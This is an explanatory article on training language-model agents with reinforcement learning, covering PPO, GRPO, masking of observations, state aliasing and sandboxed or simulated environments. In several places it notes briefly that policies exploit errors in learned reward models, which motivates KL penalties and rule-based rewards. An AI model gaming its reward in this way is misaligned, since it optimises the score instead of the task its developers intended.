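# Multi-turn training of language-model agents as reinforcement learning

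## Reinforcement learning and single-response training of language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results, without being shown the correct action. Developers of large language models first used it on single responses, where an episode ends after the model writes one answer to one prompt and receives one score. They now also use it for agentic training, in which the model runs code, searches the web or edits files, reads the result and acts again within the same episode. Most of the algorithms for agentic training come from single-response training, where developers had adopted them from work on robots and video games.

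### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a driverless taxi works a shift of four rides. It starts in the city centre, where it can take a local passenger for a fare of 10 and stay in the centre, or take a passenger to the suburbs for 15. From the suburbs, the only available ride is a short trip back to the centre for 2.

The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, here the taxi's location and the number of rides left. The *action* is the choice of passenger, and the *reward* is the fare. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. One shift is an *episode*, and an episode's total reward is its *return*. The record of an episode under a policy is a *rollout* or *trajectory*.

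A policy that always takes the highest fare on offer earns 15 + 2 + 15 + 2 = 34. Staying in the centre all shift earns 40. The best policy takes three local passengers and then a suburban one, for a return of 45. The suburban ride is best taken last because no later fares depend on where it ends. The right choice in the centre therefore depends on how many rides remain, so the state should include that count.

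Many formulations also *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum, and with γ = 0 only the next fare counts. The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. Over two rides that end in the centre, a trip to the suburbs and back is worth 15 + 2γ and two local rides are worth 10 + 10γ, so the suburban trip is worth more when γ is below 0.625.

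A problem of this shape is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. Anything earlier matters only through what it has left in the state. (If the policy sees only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the usual frame for agents.)

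Now suppose the company returns the taxi to the centre after every ride, instantly and for free. Each ride is then its own episode, and the suburban passenger is always the better pick. This is a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the policy is given a situation (the context), makes one choice and receives a reward, and the choice doesn't affect the next situation. The policy still has to learn by trial, because it receives only the reward for the option it chose, but it never has to give up reward now for a better position later.

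### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For any text so far, it gives a probability to every possible next token. That already makes it a policy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, spell out the correspondence: the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends that token to the text. Write θ for the model's weights, *x* for the prompt and *y* for a response made of tokens *y₁* to *y_T*. The probability of the whole response is then the product of the token probabilities:

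$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

So one can look at the same model as making thousands of small choices or a single large one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for single-response training. OpenAI first fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on answers that human labelers had written. The labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The difference between two responses' numbers is the log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second, so a response that scores 1 point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. In each episode,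 the model receives a customer's prompt and responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. The paper calls this a "bandit environment".

A reward model only approximates human judgments, and a policy that optimises hard against it will exploit its errors. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started from (the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that preference, because the figure includes the effect of the written demonstrations, and the preference fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt.

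### The policy-gradient update

Training should raise the expected reward. The obstacle is that a labeler's ranking or a program's test result has no slope with respect to the model's weights, so ordinary calculus cannot pass through it. The *policy gradient* goes around the reward instead, in a derivation that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) set out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

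$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where *J* is the expected reward for the prompt. The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself writes, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. In words: let the model respond, then shift the weights so as to make each sampled response more likely, with a push proportional to its reward. This is the REINFORCE algorithm.

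The same steps work when an environment replies between actions. The probability of a rollout then also includes the environment's transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient. Training therefore requires only samples from the environment, not a model of it, which is largely why the method extends easily from chat responses to agents.

Raw rewards make for a noisy estimate. If four responses score 7, 8, 9 and 10, every one of them gets a push upwards, and only the differences between the pushes carry any information. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* that does not depend on the action. Since the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, pushing them all with equal weight cancels out on average, so the baseline removes noise without biasing the result. The natural baseline is the return that the policy gets on average from the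 same situation. What remains is the *advantage*: how much better an action did, or is expected to do, than that average. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimator as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t \,\big]$$

with *s* for the state, *a* for the action and *Â* for the estimated advantage. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely, one with a negative advantage less likely.

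### PPO: clipped updates and a critic

Sampling is expensive, and it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch of rollouts. The plain estimator handles this badly. After the first step the data no longer come from the current policy, and further steps often wreck it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, limits the damage through the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. The objective is

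$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\big]$$

with ε at, for example, 0.2. Suppose that a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and turned out to have a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. With a negative advantage the floor is 0.08. The minimum in the formula covers the opposite case: when a probability has moved the wrong way, the full penalty stands and the update can still pull it back.

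On seven simulated robot tasks, the unclipped version averaged −0.39, the version with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

PPO usually computes its advantages using a *critic*, a learned model that predicts the return from a given situation. A good critic can distinguish the good parts of a response from the bad ones. If it estimates the chance of a correct answer at 0.6 before a line of working and 0.2 after it, the line looks like a mistake, and its tokens receive negative advantages even though the score comes only at the end of the response.

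*DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the critic is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and compute to language-model training. Usually only the last token receives a reward, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once in the standard setup: the policy, the frozen reference copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic.

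### GRPO: comparing responses to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, drops the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. For response *i* in the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the response receives this same number. The rest resembles PPO, with clipped ratios and a KL penalty, although the penalty now sits in the objective itself and no longer in the reward.

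Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and a checker gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer, 408, and 0 for anything else. If the model generates four responses and one is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
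| 3 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes response 1 more likely and the others less likely. If three responses had been correct, each would have received an advantage of +0.58 and the incorrect one −1.73. The advantage is always larger in magnitude for the rarer outcome. If all four responses are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal, so some later methods filter out such prompts.

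GRPO also penalizes the correct steps in a failed response, which the table does not show. Suppose response 2 correctly split the product into 340 + 68 but then made an error in the addition. GRPO penalizes the split as much as the error. Over many samples this tends to even out, because correct splits also appear in successful responses, but a single group is not enough to distinguish the correct step from the error.

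DeepSeek later used GRPO on a much larger scale. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training the model R1-Zero with 16 responses per question and 32 questions per step. Rewards came from rules that checked whether the final answer matched, whether the code passed its tests, and whether the response kept to the required format. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Settings vary a good deal between projects. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 itself, the team set ε to 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before the clip took effect. It warned that low values cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

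Most of these methods predate their use in chatbots. Williams published REINFORCE in 1992, and in 2016 Ranzato and colleagues applied it to small recurrent networks, using automatic scores for translation and summarization as rewards. PPO followed in 2017 as a method for controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. InstructGPT applied PPO to general instruction-following in 2022. GRPO appeared in 2024 and became widely known a year later through R1. Research on tool-using agents then grew so fast that *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than five hundred papers.

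### What a sequential problem adds

In single-response training, the prompt is the context and the whole response is treated as one choice. The model receives nothing from outside between the first token and the last. Clay and colleagues describe training with a checkable, response-level reward as the simplified setting of a contextual bandit, and Zhang and colleagues formulate this older kind of training as a one-step decision process. Generation can also be described as a sequence of token-by-token decisions, and how far it formally reduces to a bandit is a separate question. Even a long response involves no outside input. R1-Zero's responses could run to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, and included checking and backtracking, but the policy generated all of that text.

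When a model instead has to repair a broken program and can run commands on a computer, an episode consists of *turns*. Each turn is a complete model output followed by the environment's reply.

An agent's actions change the situations it faces later. If it deletes a configuration file in turn two, every later turn takes place on a machine without that file. In single-response training, the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model just wrote. Each token changes only the text that later tokens continue.

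Consequences are also delayed. The missing file may do no harm until the program starts up in turn nine, and the score may come only after the last turn, when a set of hidden tests runs. A score given at the end of an episode is called an *outcome reward*. Early mistakes in a single response also have delayed effects, as the multiplication example showed, but an agent's mistakes affect the score through the machine's responses as well as the model's own text.

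In multi-turn training, the policy also receives *observations*, which are text or data it did not produce, such as an error message, a search result or a user's reply. In single-response training, it receives none after the prompt. Clay and colleagues exclude live dialogue from their analysis because the next state would then depend on the human's reply. With observations, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. For example, running the tests before editing the code fixes nothing, and is useful only because the result can change the next edit.

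The following sections examine whether agentic training has each of these three features, which can occur separately. For example, a call to a calculator returns a number that the model did not write but changes nothing outside the conversation.

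## Writing a multi-turn episode as a decision process

Before training an agent, a developer has to decide what counts as one step, what input the policy gets at each step, and how much a late reward is worth at an early step. Most papers on agentic training model the episode as a POMDP but define its parts differently. Some of these differences are only notation, but others affect how an update changes the weights.

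### From one step to many

A POMDP adds two things to a Markov decision process: a set of possible observations, and a rule that determines which observation the policy receives in a given state. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the tuple

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \gamma)$$

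which lists the states, actions, transition rule, reward function, possible observations, observation rule and discount. Their example is TextWorld, a text adventure game. The agent writes "go south", the game moves the player, and the agent reads that it is now in front of a garden. The state is the complete game world, including rooms and objects that the agent has not come across. The agent only ever gets the descriptions.

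The survey by Zhang and colleagues contrasts this process with single-response training, element by element:

| Element | Single-response training | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | A changing world state $s_t$, of which the policy receives an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$ |
| Action | A piece of text | Text, or a structured action such as a tool call |
| Transition | The episode ends, with certainty | $s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
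| Reward | One score, $r(a)$ | A score at each step: for completing the task, for partial progress, or 0 |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\big]$ |

Two of these entries need qualifying. The survey states that only structured actions, not plain text, can change the environment. This is true of the outside world, but a plan the agent writes in turn one stays in its context and affects what it does in turn five. The survey also has the agent choose its action from the current observation. In turn nine that observation might be "3 tests failed", which is useless without the task and a record of the edits so far. In a POMDP the best action generally depends on everything the agent has observed and done, so Wang and Ammanabrolu condition the policy on the *history*, which consists of the task and all earlier actions and observations.

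Even then the notation is loose. Their history formally contains states, though a footnote explains that observations stand in for them. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for training agents on websites, games and simulated experiments, writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Read literally, this gives the policy access to the whole hidden state, but the software passes it only text.

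### Tokens, turns and composite states

The simplest choice of action is the next token, as in single-response training. In a multi-turn episode, the policy appends tokens until its turn ends, and the environment then appends a block of its own. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that transitions are then no longer deterministic, because the text so far does not determine what the environment will return. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this also makes the critic harder to train. They expect the critic to learn a blurred average, because it is fitted both to the many steps that add a single token and to the few that add a page of tool output.

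They therefore take the whole turn as the action. The state is the history up to the latest observation, and every transition consists of one response followed by one reply. A turn's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio that PPO clips is the product of the token ratios. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, the turn's ratio is 1.002²⁰⁰, or about 1.49, which is well outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 even though each token's ratio is well within it. Li and colleagues mention the geometric mean of the token ratios as a more stable alternative, which here would be 1.002.

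A third version keeps the turn as the action but splits the state in two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, a framework for training one model on several kinds of task at once, define a *composite state* $s_t = (s_t^{\text{env}}, s_t^{\text{ctx}})$. The first part is the environment, such as the files on a machine, and the second is the text in the model's context. For a turn with tokens $y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,L_t}$,

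$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{L_t} P_\theta\big(y_{t,k} \mid s_t^{\text{ctx}},\, y_{t,<k}\big)$$

The environment part appears on the left but not on the right. It affects the reward and the next state, but it influences the model's choice only through the text. Two agents with identical contexts on different machines will act with the same probabilities, but one may succeed where the other fails. This is the most exact of the three versions because it separates what the policy can respond to from what decides the result.

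A training system can let the trainer assign credit to either tokens or turns. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this by storing each turn as a record of what the model saw, what it did, what came back, the reward and the next observation. This design is meant to avoid a problem in some earlier systems, which saved rollouts as plain messages and converted them back into tokens for training. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, so the trainer may compute probabilities for tokens the model never produced and put the boundaries between turns in the wrong place.

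### Discounting per token and per turn

Dividing an episode into finer steps changes the return only when rewards are discounted (γ < 1), but the change can then be very large.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in two stages, first with a context of 65,000 tokens and then with 131,000 tokens and twice as many turns. Suppose an episode fills the larger context in 64 turns and the only reward comes at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per turn, a reward 64 turns away keeps 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%, of its weight. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward 131,000 tokens away keeps about 10⁻⁵⁷² of its weight, which rounds to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so an early action would get no credit for the final result. To match the per-turn discount, the per-token value would have to be about 0.999995.

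PPO's usual advantage estimator, generalized advantage estimation, has a second factor, λ, that reduces the weight of distant steps in the same way. When λ is well below 1 per token, a final reward reaches the early turns almost entirely through the critic's predictions, so their advantage estimates depend heavily on the critic's accuracy. Copying either factor from a token-level system into a turn-level one changes its effect, because it then applies once per turn instead of once per token.

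*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn as an action but discounts by the number of tokens the model wrote in it. This makes the episode a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which actions take varying amounts of time. At a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, a 2,000-token turn reduces all later rewards by 18%, and a 200-token turn reduces them by 2%. This discounting favors policies that think less before acting, even if nobody wanted brevity. Developers who do want brevity can penalize length directly. The software-engineering project, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows linearly once the agent exceeds a set number of steps.

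Discounting by turn suits tasks where each turn's output can be scored. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write and repeatedly revise GPU programs, and rewards each turn with the discounted sum of its own score and the scores of later turns. A poor draft can therefore earn credit for leading to a better version.

### The gradient of a multi-turn episode

Write $h_t$ for the history before action $a_t$, including the latest observation $o_t$. The probability of a complete rollout τ, hidden states included, is

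$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} O(o_t \mid s_t)\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where ρ gives the probability of each starting state, *O* that of each observation and *P* that of each transition. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with the environment's terms in one group and the policy's in another:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\log \rho(s_0) + \sum_t \big[\log O(o_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}}$$

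Only the second group depends on the weights θ, so the first drops out of the gradient and the REINFORCE formula for single responses becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{k=1}^{L_t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid h_t,\, y_{t,<k}) \Big]$$

with $R(\tau)$ for the return. The inner sum runs over the tokens of one turn and the outer one over turns. The advantage then replaces the return, as before. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the trainer can drop those from its term without biasing the result.

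The derivation holds even if the environment is stochastic and the model does not know the state. The environment still affects the gradient because it determines which rollouts occur and how they score. However, its probabilities must not depend on θ once the state and action are given. This condition would fail if, for example, the model being trained also played the user, because the environment would then contain the same weights.

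### Masking the observations

A rollout is one long sequence of tokens, some from the model and some from the environment, and the model computes a probability for every token in a single pass. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that observation tokens enter the context but "receive no probability", which follows from the derivation. Trainers implement this with a *mask*, which multiplies the loss by 1 at each token the model wrote and by 0 at every other token.

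The model can still see the masked tokens. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, stresses that in later turns the model must still be able to read the rows that earlier queries returned. Without a mask, training would push the model to reproduce those rows from memory.

Leaving observation tokens unmasked is harmful as well as wasteful, because they receive the rollout's advantage like any other token. The update makes the tool's output more likely if the episode succeeds and less likely if it fails. For example, an accurate error message becomes less likely under the model if the agent later runs out of turns. Updates with equal weight cancel on average for tokens the policy samples itself, but not for observation tokens, which come from a different distribution. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in gradient size when the environment returns something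 unexpected.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the mask's effect on final performance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer factual questions using a search engine that returned three Wikipedia passages per query. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference. After PPO training with the mask, the model answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average across seven question sets, compared with 34.3% without it. The masked version scored higher on all seven, by 6 to 13 percentage points.

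The unmasked model still beat a standard baseline that used retrieved passages but no reinforcement learning, which scored 30.4%. A developer who left out the mask could therefore see the score improve and not notice the mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask piece by piece as the rollout is generated, and stopping the program if the mask and the token sequence differ in length or if the mask contains no policy tokens.

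The mask should also depend on who wrote the text, not on its style. When Search-R1's model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text should be masked even though it is in the first person, because the policy did not write it.

Masking keeps observations out of the policy gradient, but a model can still learn from them through a second loss. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal and added a next-token prediction loss on the terminal's output. This loss had a weight of 0.05 whether the episode succeeded or failed, so it never trained the model to assign a lower probability to output the terminal had actually produced. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 5.17% with the extra loss and 2.70% with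 GRPO alone. A 14-billion-parameter model had success rates of 10.79% and 5.17%, respectively. At a weight of 0.2, some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

The benefit seems to depend on the starting point. When Shrivastava and colleagues began with a model that had already imitated about 15,000 expert episodes, the extra loss raised its success rate only from 7.64% to 7.87%. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) also started from models that had imitated expert episodes, and the same loss lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.3% to 9.6%. They got better results by training models to predict observations during the imitation stage and then running GRPO with the usual mask. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's final rate from 5.6% to 7.2%. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate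 on a single attempt from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. The last difference is a little under two standard errors, which cover variation between attempts by the same trained model but not between training runs.

### A key in one of four files

A small example shows what observations add. A key is in one of four files, each equally likely, and the agent has to name the right file. It may first make one tool call that reveals the location. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.

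Suppose that the agent answers without looking, and names file *i* with probability $q_i$. Its choice cannot depend on the location, so its chance of success is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\, q_i \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Neither more training nor a larger model can raise this success rate above 25%, because the policy lacks the information it needs when it acts. If the agent makes the call, reads "file 3" in the reply and answers "file 3", it can succeed every time. If it makes the call but ignores the reply, its success rate is still 25%.

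The tool call earns no reward itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per turn, calling the tool before answering has an expected return of 0.99, while the best guess without it has an expected return of 0.25. The agent should therefore call the tool first unless the call carries a penalty of more than 0.74.

The gradient for such a rollout has one term for deciding to call the tool and one for answering "file 3" after reading the reply. It has no term for the reply itself. Nobody could predict the reply with better than 25% accuracy before the call, and an update that left it unmasked would only teach the model which locations happened to come up in training.

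Su and colleagues found something similar in a much larger setting. They worked with agents that complete tasks by calling the interfaces of simulated apps, and tried a popular method in which the model learns to match, token by token, a copy of itself that has seen extra instructions. In one example, the trained model, running without those instructions, queried the wrong interface, declared the task done after one turn and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, the method left the agent performing worse than the untrained model. In the file example, this is like a student learning to answer at once by copying a teacher who can do so because they already know where the key is.

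### When the model sees only part of its history

The formulas so far assume that the model sees its full history, but long episodes often don't fit in the context window. In *Kevin*, the reasoning alone would have brought the context to 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns, so the system discards earlier reasoning and keeps the model's own summary of its changes. The policy then acts on a context $c_t = \psi(h_t)$, where ψ is the rule that cuts or condenses the history. Agent-R1 makes this rule an explicit part of the environment, so developers can change it from task to task.

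If ψ drops the tool's reply in the file example, four different histories become the same context and the success rate falls back to 25%. *RTPO* (Li et al.) calls this *state aliasing*. The best policy on shortened contexts can be worse than the best policy on full histories, and training cannot close that gap.

They also describe an outright error, in which the agent acts on a shortened context but the trainer recomputes its probabilities from the full history. Suppose the reply was cut from the context, so the agent guessed among the four files with probability 0.25 each. Given the full history, the same model would put 0.98 on the right file and about 0.007 on each of the others. After a lucky guess, the PPO ratio is 0.98/0.25, or 3.9, before any update. The advantage is positive and the ratio is already above the upper clipping limit. After a wrong guess, the advantage is negative and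 the ratio is about 0.03, which is below the lower limit. Clipping removes the gradient in both cases, so the policy learns nothing about answering. The remedy is to save the exact context the model saw at each turn and compute both probabilities from it.

The choice of ψ can greatly affect accuracy. *ECHO* (2026), which is unrelated to the terminal project of the same name, trains agents that have to gather evidence within a limited context. Accuracy on held-out questions was 28.9% with plain GRPO, 36.1% with rolling summaries, and 43.4% with a method that selects which earlier turns to keep. With a different base model, rolling summaries fell to 13.3% by step 50, well below plain GRPO at 22.9%. The selective method also changes how credit reaches earlier turns, so better memory does not explain all of its lead.

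### Hidden state, turn limits and determinism

Even a complete history can omit parts of the environment's state. Shrivastava and colleagues describe terminal output as a lossy projection of the machine's state, which includes the file system, running processes and hidden details of the task. A command that edits a file in place, for example, may print nothing. The agent can recover some of the missing information, for instance by listing a directory, but it can never see the hidden tests. Two rollouts with identical text can therefore end differently, which makes credit estimates less reliable.

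When an episode has a turn limit, the number of turns left belongs in the state, like the taxi's remaining rides. An agent with ten turns left should run the tests, but with one left it should submit what it has. *RTPO* adds the turn number to the state. A model with its full history can count the turns it has used, but it can't plan around an *interaction budget* it hasn't been told. Raising the budget partway through training, as the software-engineering project did, changes the decision problem as well as the length of the episodes.

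Wang and Ammanabrolu tested several step budgets on TextWorld quests that take four steps to solve. A small model trained with PPO succeeded on 55% with a budget of 6 steps, 73% with 8, 80% with 12 and 88% with 16. They call the gains beyond 8 steps marginal, although 15 points seems like a lot. Some of the increase didn't come from learning, since the untrained model's success rate also rose from 5% to 17%. On software tasks, going from 10 to 40 tool calls raised the trained model's success rate from 3% to 22%. The token allowance doubled at the same time, so the extra calls may not explain the whole increase.

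The papers differ on whether the next state can be random. The survey allows it, while Wang and Ammanabrolu specify a deterministic transition function, as do Xi and colleagues, whose paper describes its web tasks as interaction with "dynamic websites". One can reconcile the two approaches by putting everything that could vary into the hidden state, including the server's clock, its stored data and the seed of its random number generator. The current state and the action then determine the next state, but the website is still just as unpredictable to the agent, which sees none of those things.

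The gradient is the same under either description. The difference matters when a trainer wants to return to an earlier turn and try another action, because that requires restoring the hidden part of the state as well as the text. AgentGym-RL partly solves this for its own copies of websites by resetting each server to its initial state after every episode, which is impossible on the open web.

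## Choosing an environment that may be random or may change

A developer who wants to train an agent to shop online could use a resettable copy of a shop's website, a file of stored replies, a second language model that simulates the shop, or the shop itself. The choice affects cost and realism, as well as whether the environment is random or changes during training. An episode may succeed by luck if the same action can bring different replies, and the agent may learn habits that no longer work if the shop changes during training.

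### Four kinds of environment

| Environment | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable sandbox | Actions have lasting effects, but only the failures its builders thought of occur | Engineering work for every new domain | High: each episode starts from a state the trainer chooses | Small while the sandbox holds |
| Cached replies | Real replies, but frozen and unaffected by the agent's earlier actions | One round of collection, then almost nothing | Complete | Almost none |
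| Simulator played by a model | Plausible text that may be false | Computing time for a second model | Partial: the trainer can freeze the model, but its replies still vary | Small, because only text comes back |
| Live system | Full | Fees, delays and rate limits | None | The agent acts on real people and machines |

Sandboxes suit tools that change something. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, built 20 servers with 343 tools in total. One simulates a bank with 17 tools, another a file system with 40, and others a car, a trading desk and a team chat. Each runs as a separate program and offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets a model look up the available tools and call them. Every rollout gets its own session and state, so if one rollout empties a bank account, the money is still there in the next. The paper calls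 these servers "live" because they execute the calls, but the services are simulated and the trainer can reset them.

A sandbox also needs tasks that fit its contents. If a language model makes up the request "refund order 12345" and the shop has no such order, every attempt fails. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore had a program look up which accounts, cities and devices existed on each server, and gave the results to the model that wrote the tasks. They then replayed each finished conversation on a freshly reset server and discarded it if the error rate was above 30%. After training on the resulting data, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.2 points higher on a test of multi-turn tool use, while an 8-billion-parameter model from another family scored only 0.1 points higher. The project also introduced a new reward formula, so these figures don't show how much the servers contributed.

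The paper presents its servers as an improvement on cached replies, which an earlier project had used for a single domain. Suppose an account holds 100 and the agent transfers 80. A cache that stores one reply per call will report a balance of 100 before and after the transfer. It will also confirm a second transfer of 80, which a working server would refuse. Abdelaziz and colleagues list insufficient balances and expired coupons among the failures that a cache misses.

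Their argument is weaker for lookups. They describe their own map server as mostly stateless, and a stored distance between two cities stays correct whatever the agent did earlier. The fixed copy of Wikipedia behind Search-R1 works for the same reason. A cache still has no reply to a call that nobody made while collecting it, and an agent that explores will make many such calls.

### A language model as the search engine

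In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that simulates one. They first let a model answer questions using a real search engine and recorded its queries and the documents returned. A judge model labeled each document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy otherwise. They then fine-tuned the simulator on these examples, so that changing a word or two in its prompt switches it between writing five useful documents and five noisy ones, each about 30 words long.

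The simulator's prompt also contains the agent's question and the correct answer. This widens what a small simulator can write about, but it may also make the search too easy, because a vague query can return the answer just as a precise one can. The "useful" documents are also unreliable. One of them, written for a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, correctly lists Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. The trainer masks these documents, but the policy still learns to act on their errors.

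Training starts with mostly useful documents and moves towards noisy ones. If a fraction *x* of training is complete, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p(x) = p_{\text{start}} + \frac{4^x - 1}{3}\,(p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})$$

For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the probability rose from 0 to 0.75. It was 0.25 halfway through and about 0.46 at the three-quarter mark, so most of the increase came in the second half.

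At test time, all the trained models used real Google results. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy across seven question sets and the cost of about 64,000 searches in a somewhat larger run.

| Search engine during training | Correct answers | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.5% | $17.70 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 33.5% | $35.40 |
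| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 34.5% | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.8% | $586.70 |

Without any reinforcement learning, the same policy answered 8.8% correctly. Even a poor simulator therefore provided most of the gain.

When Sun and colleagues kept the probability of noise at 0.5 throughout, the largest simulator's result fell to 32.6%, about the same as with the real engine, so a simulated Google isn't inherently better for training than Google itself. They credit the gradual increase in difficulty for the simulator's better result. However, the gradual schedule for this policy ended at 0.25, so it also had less noise overall, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It does show that a simulator can replace a search engine when the task is to find short factual answers. A simulator whose text merely looks right would be much less useful in place of a compiler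 or a bank.

DeepResearcher (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained on the real web, sending its queries to commercial search engines. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this performs well, but object to its cost and to the unpredictable quality of the documents. The run in their cost estimate had 64,000 rollouts and averaged only about one search per rollout. At the same price per search, an agent that searched 20 times per rollout would have cost nearly $12,000 in search fees.

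### Randomness and non-stationarity

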